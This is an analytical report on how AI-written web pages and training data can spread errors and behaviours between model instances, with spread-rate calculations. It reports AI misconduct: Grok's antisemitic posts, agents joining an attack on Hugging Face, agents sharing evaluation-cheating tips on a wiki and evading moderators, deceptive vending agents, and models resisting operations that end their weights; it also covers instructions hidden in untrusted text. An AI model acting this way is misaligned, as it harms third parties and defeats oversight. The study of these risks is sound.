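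The meme came from a separate failure on July 8, 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed the posts on an update that had accidentally restored old instructions, not on a web search. One was to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, which led Grok to go along with extremist posts in the same thread. The update was live for 16 hours.

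Together, the two failures form a loop in which people spread something Grok wrote and a later search brought it back to Grok. But much of what Grok found was probably people's posts about the incident, not text written by the same model. xAI also didn't report that Grok became more extreme after finding the meme. A false surname is closer to a factual error than to a new disposition. The searches for Musk's views could affect more answers, since they could influence what Grok said on any controversial subject.

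A model may be especially likely to believe a page about itself because it has little reliable self-knowledge to check the page against. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their actual behavior in nine evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28).

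Descriptions can change a model's choices if developers train the model on them. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on texts about what the model is, such as its weights or a single running instance. The texts contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights, and models that learned to identify with a single instance became 52 points more likely to reject one that would end the instance. These changes came from training rather than from reading a page. The Grok case shows that a model can repeat a description it has just read, but nobody seems to have tested whether a description on a retrieved page changes behavior on other tasks.

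### Examples of bad conduct

When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as reckless financial advice, the model sometimes behaves badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues found that a few examples in the context can have the same effect without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on how the examples are presented.

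Researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports. In one format, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a space for the assistant's next answer. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice on each subject.

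With the sample exchanges, 30.6% of answers were misaligned for the financial advice and 32.3% for the sports advice, compared to 0.6% and 0.8% with the documents. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers excluded all questions related to money, health or physical risk.

In a follow-up with one set of financial advice, they tried other formats to find out what caused the difference.

| How the harmful advice appeared | Misaligned answers |
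|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0% |

The same request had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. Broad misalignment therefore required both bad content and a request to continue it. xAI's account of the July 8 outburst describes the same combination: extremist posts and an instruction to match their tone.

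The log without a request is the format most relevant to the retrieval loop, because it resembles the chatbot conversations that people publish. Its 3.9% comes from five of 128 answers, so it is weak evidence that such pages have more effect than ordinary articles.

Liu and colleagues also tried a written description of a misaligned character in place of the examples. With the description, 68.8% of answers were misaligned in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version. A description in the prompt can therefore change a model's behavior broadly, but the researchers did not test a description that the model found through a search.

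The results varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples and never after the documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either format, but they were tested with only 32 answers per condition, so their true rates could still be several percent.

In the most relevant test, Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half harmful and half safe, and retrieved the eight that best matched each question for Gemini to read. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers about finance and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. When it told the model to follow the documents' behavior, 18.8% and 54.5% were unsafe. In the finance test, this instruction had a smaller effect on unrelated questions, raising misaligned answers from zero to 4.5% of those the researchers could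 score, a difference that could be due to chance.

Examples can change a model's behavior, but retrieved examples had little effect unless the prompt asked the model to imitate them. That is more reassuring for an agent that looks up a fact than for one that looks up a procedure, because copying a procedure is a kind of imitation. If a Tarn tutorial on changing a live server leaves out the step of copying the backups first, an agent that follows it will skip that step too. The harmful advice in these experiments was also easy to recognize, and nobody seems to have tested whether less obvious bad habits carry over to other tasks.

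### Agents that respond to posts and messages

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) concerns an agent that revises its own earlier posts. In-context reward hacking happens when a model pursues a goal through repeated feedback in a way that causes harmful side effects, without any change to its weights. Suppose a company asks an agent to get more replies to its posts. The agent rereads a post that did well, writes a slightly more provocative version, and starts the next one from that. After ten rounds, the posts could be much more hostile than the company wanted.

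Here, the effect depends largely on the agent's goal. The agent can learn from the old post which direction succeeded, but it would have no reason to go further in that direction if it had no interest in replies. Reading the post once in a search result is therefore a much weaker test of the same effect.

Messages between agents in longer simulations provide some evidence. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li (2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses. About 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a similar reply by 1.65, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%.

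An email gives an agent something to react to, and the agent may lie because a competitor lied to it first. A web page usually doesn't provoke its reader in this way. Posts on a shared platform are more like web pages, but their influence is hard to isolate. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found strong social influence on Chirper.ai, where all the users are AI agents, but similar agents also tended to connect with one another, so two connected agents may post similar things without either having influenced the other.

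### Instructions on a page

An ordinary document contains no request for the model to continue it, but one can be added. In another test, Liu and colleagues put this request inside the block of untrusted text, along with the harmful advice, and Gemini gave misaligned answers between 40% and 56% of the time. When the system prompt included an instruction to treat the whole block as evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in any of the four comparisons, each with 105 answers.

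Gemini followed a user's request to continue harmful text whether that text appeared as its own earlier answers or as tool output. The source made a difference for Grok 4.1, which gave misaligned answers 35% of the time for finance and 19% for sports when the text appeared as its own earlier answers, but at most 2% when it appeared as tool output. Web search results are tool output, so a model like Grok 4.1 may have some protection even without a special prompt.

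These tests show that instructions in untrusted text can broadly change a susceptible model's behavior, and that a system prompt can prevent this. They don't show that the same prompt would stop someone who kept looking for ways around it. The retrieval loop can happen without such a person, but its pages will still contain instructions. An agent can't use a tutorial if it ignores every instruction in it. It has to follow "enter this value" while ignoring "don't tell the administrator". Instructions it should ignore are harder to recognize when they look like a normal part of the job.

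### Ordinary books and web research

Most web pages contain neither harmful examples nor commands to the reader. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest large test with ordinary text. The researchers asked models 51 political survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then either read works by conservative or progressive figures, up to 80,000 words long, or researched such a topic on the web, and answered the same questions again. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a political position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

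| Model | Opinions changed after reading | Opinions changed after research | Actions changed after reading | Actions changed after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

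Every model changed fewer opinions after research than after reading, but their actions changed at similar rates in both conditions. GPT-5's stated opinions hardly changed after research, but one in ten of its actions did. Asking the model only for its opinions would have missed most of these changes.

The figures probably overstate the effect of the text. They count every answer that changed, and a model that is almost evenly divided on a question may change its answer without reading anything. A comparison with models that read something neutral would show how much of the change is due to the political content. The books also argued for particular views, and some of those arguments may have persuaded the model. Persuasion would still be a change in behavior, but a narrower one than a new tendency toward dishonesty or carelessness.

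### A hidden statistical trace

Subliminal learning might let a page influence a model in a way that no reader could see, whereas in the other three routes a person could in principle read the page and see what might influence the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. Although the numbers contained no mention of cats, the student's responses sometimes showed enthusiasm for cats too.

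This would be a natural concern for same-model text, because the effect generally depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that it also depends on "divergence tokens", the rare tokens on which teachers with different traits would differ. Hiding these tokens during training mostly removes the effect, so the student is learning from slight differences in word choice that have no meaning to a human reader.

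Subliminal learning also appears brittle, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. These experiments change the student's weights, whereas an agent's weights stay the same when it reads a page. A trace that affects a model trained on web pages may therefore have no effect on an agent that only retrieves them.

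Two studies looked for a similar effect without training. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told models that they loved a number, then measured how likely they were to name each of 18 animals as their favorite. Velmurugan also ran the reverse test, telling the models that they loved an animal and measuring their preference for each number. If a number and an animal are linked inside the model, both tests should show it. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11 in the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, 0.08 in the larger one and about −0.05 in two small Qwen models. Even telling a model directly that it loved a number therefore had only a weak and inconsistent connection with its choice of animal.

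Much stronger effects are possible when someone selects the text carefully. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, asked a Qwen model whether it preferred 5 or 7, after a list of ten animals that had nothing to do with the question. By changing only the animals, they could make it choose either number with a probability of 99.3%. Small effects from individual details roughly add up:

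log-odds of an answer ≈ b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

Here b₀ is the model's starting tendency, and each of the other b terms is the effect of one detail. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, and a page contains twenty irrelevant details that each shift the log-odds by 0.2. If all twenty shifts favor the same option, its probability rises from 50% to 98%. If the direction of each shift is random, most of the effects cancel, and the probability usually ends up between about 30% and 70%.

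Boix-Adsera and Tessler got their strongest results by using thousands of measurements to choose details that pushed in the same direction. Ordinary web pages are not selected this way. A model with a particular trait might produce details that lean slightly in one direction, because the trait affected all its word choices, but nobody seems to have measured whether this is enough to influence another instance. The experiments also measured answers to single questions, so it remains untested whether a hidden trace in text that a model only reads can change its behavior across tasks.

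### Whether the effect outlasts the task

The effect of reading a page normally ends with the task, but it can last longer if the agent saves notes that later agents read. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make an agent misaligned. They found that later agents with normal prompts sometimes carried out the goals in the first agent's notes, even after 100 sessions of unrelated work.

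In July 2026, some OpenAI agents found a way to leave messages for others, although OpenAI had meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another during training and evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of 533 agents active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one research model, so they were mostly reading text written by the same model.

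The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignments, but joined partly because they wanted to help their "peers". Much of what they read was requests, so they were not simply copying examples. Many of them also had similar impossible tasks and the same weights, and might have tried to cheat even without the messages. The case shows that instances can act together on text that other instances wrote, but it does not show how much the text changed their dispositions.

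The messages could outlast the agents that wrote them. In Willison's timeline of the incident, OpenAI started training a new model on June 11, and that model could use messages that earlier models had left. Its agents could find the messages without the model inheriting any weights or notes of its own, just as agents can find a web page that an earlier model wrote.

METR's investigators saw a milder effect when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR noted that the transcripts might also have made the idea of colluding with other agents more prominent, though it found no specific case of Sol lying. METR had no comparison group, but its observation suggests that very long records of bad conduct could affect a reader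 more than the eight short excerpts in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether the reader passes the behavior on

The loop continues only if an agent that picks up a behavior also writes something that passes it to others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested this with a chain of agents. An agent that had adopted an idea exchanged messages with a new agent, and the conversation then disappeared from both agents' contexts. The idea could continue only if the new agent had saved it in its files. Some ideas survived ten such steps.

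The researchers had a model rewrite the messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best, so these were not typical ideas. Harmful ideas still spread less well than benign ones, and the more capable models tended to resist them. A short warning in the system prompt almost completely stopped the spread.

The ideas also changed as agents retold them. A message promoting American dominance eventually became one about the computer system the agents were running on. In another, the position on AI rights disappeared and only the practice of passing something to the next agent remained. A message can therefore keep spreading after the behavior it was supposed to cause is gone.

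On the web, a behavior would keep spreading only if each page that carried it led to at least one more, on average. This average is the reproduction number, R, and a simple version is

R = n × p × w

where n is the number of instances that read the page in one cycle, p is the probability that reading it passes on the behavior, and w is the probability that an affected instance's work becomes another page that carries it. If 1,000 instances read a page and p and w are both 1%, R is 0.1 and the behavior dies out. If both are 4%, R is 1.6 and it spreads. No published experiment seems to have measured p or w for ordinary web pages.

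For many behaviors, w is probably lower than it is for facts. An answer about keep_days contains the setting, so publishing the answer also publishes the fact. If an agent changed the setting without asking permission, a short answer won't show it. The habits most likely to spread are visible in the published work, such as writing a tutorial that gives the new setting without first telling the reader to copy the backups.

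## Search indexing and retraining as speeds of spread

The reproduction number, R, determines whether a claim or habit can keep spreading, but its speed also depends on how long each cycle takes. Another instance of the model can read a new page through search within days, while a model trained on that page usually reaches users months later. Search can therefore lead a model to repeat an error much sooner than retraining can, but the error spreads faster through search only if enough of those repeats become new pages.

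### From a new page to an AI answer

Google tells site owners that crawling a new page can take from a few days to a few weeks. Owners can ask Google to index a particular page, which typically takes about a day but can take a week or two, according to the help page for Google's *URL Inspection tool*.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the whole delay from publication to an AI answer. In April 2026 they published articles about an invented concept and put the same questions to ten AI search systems every day. Eight of the ten cited the articles within a week, with delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. The Chinese chatbot Doubao cited them on the first day, while ChatGPT's citations built up between the third and fifth days. In a separate case, one system cited a new page within an hour. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated Thomas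 Germain's hot-dog article within a day, which fits this range.

These tests show how fast the route can be under favorable conditions. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, and the articles were on large sites that AI systems already cited often. When the researchers published 40 posts about a different topic on a self-hosted blog, none were cited within a week. The Tarn post is also on a small blog, so its first reader may arrive weeks later, if at all.

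Many pages also reach AI answers long after publication. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the median cited page was 5.1 months old for Claude and 8.0 months old for ChatGPT. New pages are more common in answers about recent events. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (2026) found that 32% of the pages with dates in its sample were less than 30 days old, and that the share rose to 61% for the most time-sensitive queries.

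### From a new page to a new model

Training takes longer than search indexing because a company has to collect pages up to a cutoff date, filter them, and then train, test and release the model. The table gives the dates for three recent models.

| Model | Data cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
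| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

The dates come from Anthropic's model pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act. GPT-6 Astra's release date is the day OpenAI put it on the EU market.

A model's training data can have more than one cutoff date. OpenAI's crawler gathered web pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, but the company collected some other, unspecified training data as late as August 6, four weeks before the release.

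A page also has to wait for the next cutoff. The cutoffs for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are five months apart, so a page published between them would wait about two and a half months on average, then another two to five months for a release, or roughly five to eight months in total. However, a new release doesn't always include newer pages in its training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, apparently as its cutoff, which is the same month as for Fable 5.1, the model it replaced.

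Even a page published before the training cutoff may have no effect on the model. GPT-6 Astra's training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens, so a post of 1,000 tokens would make up less than one ten-billionth of it. In a search, the same post might be one of ten pages an agent reads. Druck and Smith cite this difference as a reason retrieval could narrow a model's answers more than retraining does.

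### Reproduction and doubling time

The earlier formula for R used one probability, w, for the chance that an instance's work becomes another page that carries the behavior. For a claim that spreads through search, w has two parts, publication and indexing:

R = n × p × u × i

Here n is the number of times instances retrieve the page in one cycle, p is the chance that an instance adopts the claim, u is the chance that someone publishes the result, and i is the chance that a search engine indexes the new page.

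The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose instances retrieve the Tarn post 200 times in a week and 40% of their answers repeat the zero. People publish 1% of those answers, and the search engine indexes half of the new pages. R is then 200 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.4, so each post causes fewer than one new post on average and the error dies out. If people publish 3% of the answers instead, R is 1.2 and the error spreads.

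If the number of new pages grows by a factor of R every T days, it doubles every

T × ln 2 / ln R

days. The table compares some weekly search loops with a retraining loop that takes 180 days.

| Route | Cycle (T) | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 7 days | 1.2 | 27 days |
| Search | 7 days | 1.1 | 51 days |
| Retraining | 180 days | 3 | 114 days |
| Search | 7 days | 1.02 | 245 days |

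A shorter cycle therefore does not guarantee faster spread. The weekly loop outpaces this retraining loop only if its R is above 3^(7/180), or about 1.044. An R of 3 is a high estimate for retraining, though, since a single post among billions of pages may have no effect on the model. That value is more plausible for a claim that already appears on many pages.

In an opinion piece for Search Engine Journal, the consultant Pedro Dias argues that contamination of AI answers spreads at the speed of web crawling rather than model releases. His evidence is that AI systems repeated invented claims, including Germain's, without any retraining. He is right about the first repeat, but Germain's test didn't track whether the answers led to further pages. Whether they did matters less to the people who read the answers, because one post can mislead every instance that finds it even if R is zero.

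Chance also matters while only a few pages carry a claim. Suppose the number of new pages that each page causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The probability q that a claim starting on one page eventually dies out is then the smallest solution of

q = e^(R(q − 1))

With an R of 1.2, q is about 69%, and with an R of 1.02 it is about 96%, so most claims would disappear early even when conditions allow them to spread.

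The doubling formula assumes that a page causes new pages for one cycle and then stops, which is rarely true on the web. Posts stay online, and AI systems often cite pages that are months old. If the post with a weekly R of 0.4 kept its place in the results for three weeks, it would cause 1.2 new posts in total. The error would then spread, but more slowly than with a weekly R of 1.2, because some of the new posts would come later.

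The other assumption is that every new page finds as many readers as the first. If people and agents search for Tarn's backup settings only 200 times a week, a second post with the same advice won't attract another 200 readers, because the same searches will return both posts. Once the posts reach everyone who searches, the number of new posts per week stays roughly constant, and each doubling takes longer than the last. For an obscure program, the first post may already reach everyone.

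Of the four probabilities and counts in the formula, adoption comes closest to having been measured. In Liu and colleagues' main test, once a system had started citing the articles about the invented concept, 32% of answers repeated one of the articles' made-up details. The figure was about 5% for an invented product and 4% for an opinion on a familiar topic. The system may not have retrieved an article for every answer, so adoption after reading could be higher. If adoption were 0.05 instead of 0.4, the Tarn post would need eight times as many readers to reach the same R.

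### Model collapse

Retraining can also change the whole range of what a model writes. In work from 2024 that Druck and Smith summarize, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on text the models had generated. This caused model collapse, in which the models' probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens, their answers lost variety, and eventually their text no longer resembled the original training data.

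One cause is sampling drift, which also narrowed the answers in the retrieval simulations. Rare material is the most likely to be lost this way. Another cause is that a model learns its training text imperfectly, because it lacks the capacity or because training doesn't find the best weights. These errors accumulate if each model trains only on the previous model's output. Tarn's -1 is rare, so it could disappear from the training text early, leaving only the zero that better-known programs use.

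The outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the older text. In the earlier calculation of sampling drift, ten new answers replaced all the old pages in each round, and variety fell by a tenth each time. If the new answers join the old pages instead, each batch makes up a smaller share of the total. With n texts in every batch, adding batch number k (counting the human originals as the first) multiplies the variety, on average, by

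1 − 1/(n × k²)

With ten texts per batch, the first addition reduces variety by 2.5% and the next by 1.1%. The losses shrink so quickly that they never total more than about 6%, however many batches are added. If each batch instead replaces the last, 61% of the variety is gone after nine rounds.

This calculation is too optimistic about real models because it leaves out errors from imperfect learning. But it is consistent with Hodel and West's experiment, in which a little human text in every round slowed the decline. Developers also keep old text. OpenAI's web data for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about March 2013, almost ten years before ChatGPT.

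Keeping human text offers less protection in search than in retraining. In Druck and Smith's Search simulation, about three quarters of the runs collapsed even though all the original pages stayed available. A model can learn something from every text its developer keeps, but an agent reads only the highest-ranked passages, and model-written pages can push human ones out of those results.

### Training on text about AI

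Training may also pass on behavior, which retrieved pages rarely did in the experiments described earlier. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and the second got web text with most documents about AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems made high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

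The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one scenario, a model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

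| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, and only on the kinds of scenario they described, which is weak evidence that such text gives a model a general tendency to misbehave. After post-training, when developers turn a model into a helpful and safe assistant, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents in other ways caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

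The second model is better evidence that ordinary web text about AI matters, because removing that text lowered the misaligned share in both groups of scenarios. However, a model trained on little text about AI may understand the scenarios less well. All four models were also small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights, and they chose between two written options rather than taking actions.

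Other language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the synthetic documents. The experiment therefore shows that training on AI-generated text can change another model's choices, but it doesn't test training on text written by the same model. The amounts of text were also large. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, or 100 million blog posts of 1,000 tokens each. A larger model might need a different share, but a few hundred careless tutorials are unlikely to have a comparable effect.

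The strongest result was the improvement from training on documents about well-behaved AI, and much of it lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A developer could deliberately train on such documents to make a model behave better.

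### Reach and reversal

A retrieved page affects only the instances that search for its topic, while an error in the weights can affect every instance, even those that don't search. The error in search is usually easier to remove, at least for the page's owner. With Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, an owner can hide a page from Google's results, usually within a day, but only for about six months. To keep it out permanently, the owner has to delete it, put it behind a password or add a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines not to list it. The tool doesn't affect other search engines, and a copy at another address needs a separate request.

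An administrator who lost backups because of the Tarn post couldn't use this tool, which works only for a site's owner. Google lets other people request an update only when a page has already changed or disappeared. The administrator would have to persuade the blogger, and then every site that had repeated the post, to correct it.

AI systems may also keep citing a page after its owner deletes it. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept throughout those four days, and several other systems occasionally cited deleted articles. The researchers suggest that the systems were using stored copies or an index that updates slowly. The test ended too soon to show how long the citations would continue.

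Removing a page's effect from a trained model is harder, because the developer can't delete the page from the weights. The developer can leave it out of the next model's training data, but that takes another training cycle, and the old model may stay in use for a long time. Anthropic plans to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027. If its training data included the Tarn post and the blogger deleted the post in February 2026, the error could still affect answers 16 months later.

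Developers can respond faster by training the finished model further or changing its system prompt, as xAI did after Grok searched for its own name. Tice and colleagues show that later training can remove some effects of the original data but leave others. A search may be enough to correct a factual error. An instance whose weights make zero the more likely answer can still answer -1 if it opens Tarn's manual and trusts it.

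### How the two routes feed each other

An error that starts in search can also enter training. If an instance repeats the Tarn post and the user publishes the answer, a crawler can collect the new page for the next model's training data. OpenAI gathered such pages for GPT-6 Astra with its own crawler and also used Common Crawl.

The answer may also reach training without anyone publishing it. OpenAI says it may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on users' privacy settings. A conversation in which an instance retrieved the Tarn post and repeated its advice could carry the error into the next model, even if the original post never entered the web data. In the formula for R, this would bypass both publication and indexing.

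OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on synthetic data it had generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for Claude Opus 5.5 as a mix of public web information, user data, synthetic data from other models and other datasets. Both companies filter their data and remove duplicates. Removing duplicates works best on close copies, so ten differently worded posts that recommend the zero may all remain.

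Once a model has learned the error, more of its instances will recommend the zero without searching, and users will publish some of those answers, which can then appear in search results. Instances that do search may also be more likely to adopt the error from the post, since models tend to adopt a source's errors when the errors match what they would have answered anyway. Suppose the weekly R is 0.9, so the error is slowly dying out, and a new model raises adoption from 0.4 to 0.5. R rises to 1.125, and the number of new posts then doubles about every 41 days.

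The same connection can help a correction spread. If the new model has learned the right setting from Tarn's manual and adoption falls from 0.4 to 0.3, R drops from 0.9 to about 0.7. The error then dies out faster, even if nobody deletes the old posts.

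## Whether the loop could make many copies fail together

A correlated failure occurs when many instances make the same harmful mistake at around the same time. It can do more damage than the same number of mistakes spread over a year, because the people repairing it may not be able to keep up, and a backup system may fail along with the system it protects.

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake this week. The average is 100 mistakes, whether or not the agents have anything in common. But the standard deviation, which measures how far weeks typically stray from the average, depends on how closely the agents' mistakes go together:

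SD = √( N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) )

Here N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of making the mistake, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. If the agents err independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10, so even a very bad week has about 130 mistakes. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. Most weeks have few mistakes, but an occasional week may have a thousand or more.

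*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to groups of agents that share a model. It distinguishes common exposure, where one fault affects every agent, from contagion, where a fault passes from agent to agent. A web page that many agents read is a common exposure. The retrieval loop adds contagion if agents that follow the page then write new pages like it. The numbers in its models are illustrative, so the paper shows how such failures could happen but not how likely they are.

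### Five conditions and the evidence for each

For the loop to cause a correlated failure, all five of these conditions have to hold.

| Condition | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|
| A page describes a harmful action | Strong, with several documented cases |
| Agents retrieve the page across many tasks | Weak, since the known cases reached few agents |
| The agents act on it without checking | Moderate for instruction files, weaker for web pages |
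| Their work produces more such pages | Weak, since people made most of the known copies |
| The spread outruns correction | Weak, with one partial case on a public wiki |

If enough agents read a single page, it could cause a correlated failure even without the fourth condition. The loop makes the page's content harder to remove, because copies remain elsewhere, and more convincing, because the copies seem to confirm one another.

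The closest real case is a command that a model invented. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces it to October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 model-written "skills" to a public code repository, apparently without review. Skills are instruction files that coding agents load for particular tasks. At least two of these included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The model had probably blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

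By January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories. An attacker could have registered the package name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and sent malicious code to anyone who ran the command. Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, registered the name first and left the package empty. After the first-day automated scans that any new package attracts, it had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, although a person running the command would look the same in the download figures.

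The command therefore reached many repositories but few running agents, and Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow". It spread mostly because people copied the original repository. About 100 of the copies kept the file in the same place, and one user put it into more than 30 projects. The loop requires agents to write new skills after reading the old ones, and there is no sign that they did.

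Agents also received this command in an instruction file rather than a search result, which probably made them more willing to run it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, introduces a project's instruction file to the model with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The project's code, like a web page, reaches the model only as tool output. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gives an example from the program pyflow, whose instruction file still listed the old location of some tests after developers moved them. An agent ran the outdated command, which found no directory and so tested nothing.

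Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that agents followed the guidance in these files more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others never. Copying a bad command from a web page into an instruction file probably makes it more dangerous, but how much more depends on the command and the agent.

The best evidence about correction comes from DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In 2026 OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, using the wiki to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent put a workaround on a backup page where the others could find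 it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who found the posts took this as a sign that the company had intervened.

Deleting pages one at a time was too slow in that case, but the operator could apparently stop all the agents. Those agents were trying to keep their message board, and no agent has a similar reason to defend a blog post about Tarn. An ordinary error should therefore be easier to remove once somebody notices it.

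### The case for serious risk

Bugs in earlier software could also affect many users at once, but a language model makes decisions in many unrelated jobs. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a fleet of agents running the same model has a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot reduce. Using models from several companies may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that failures were more correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar models and training data may settle on the same strategies without communicating.

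One counterargument is that instances with the same weights still need similar tasks and sources to make the same mistake. Sharing one model also makes some corrections faster. When Grok searched the web for its own name and found a meme, xAI could change the system prompt for every instance at once. But a developer can do this only for errors it knows about, and it can't add a line to the prompt for every obscure program.

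A few pages can also dominate the results for a rare query. Druck and Smith found that a single self-authored page was often enough to make answers converge. In their Search simulation, the search tool retrieved passages from self-authored pages more often than the pages' share of the pool would predict. If this happens on the web, one guess could become the only answer agents find.

But a page that dominates the results for a rare query affects few agents. A mass failure requires a subject that many agents look up but few people have written about. Such subjects are uncommon, but an update to a widely used program can create one by introducing a new error message. Thousands of agents may encounter the message on the same day, before anyone has explained it. The first model-written guide that a search engine indexes could then have few competing pages for several days.

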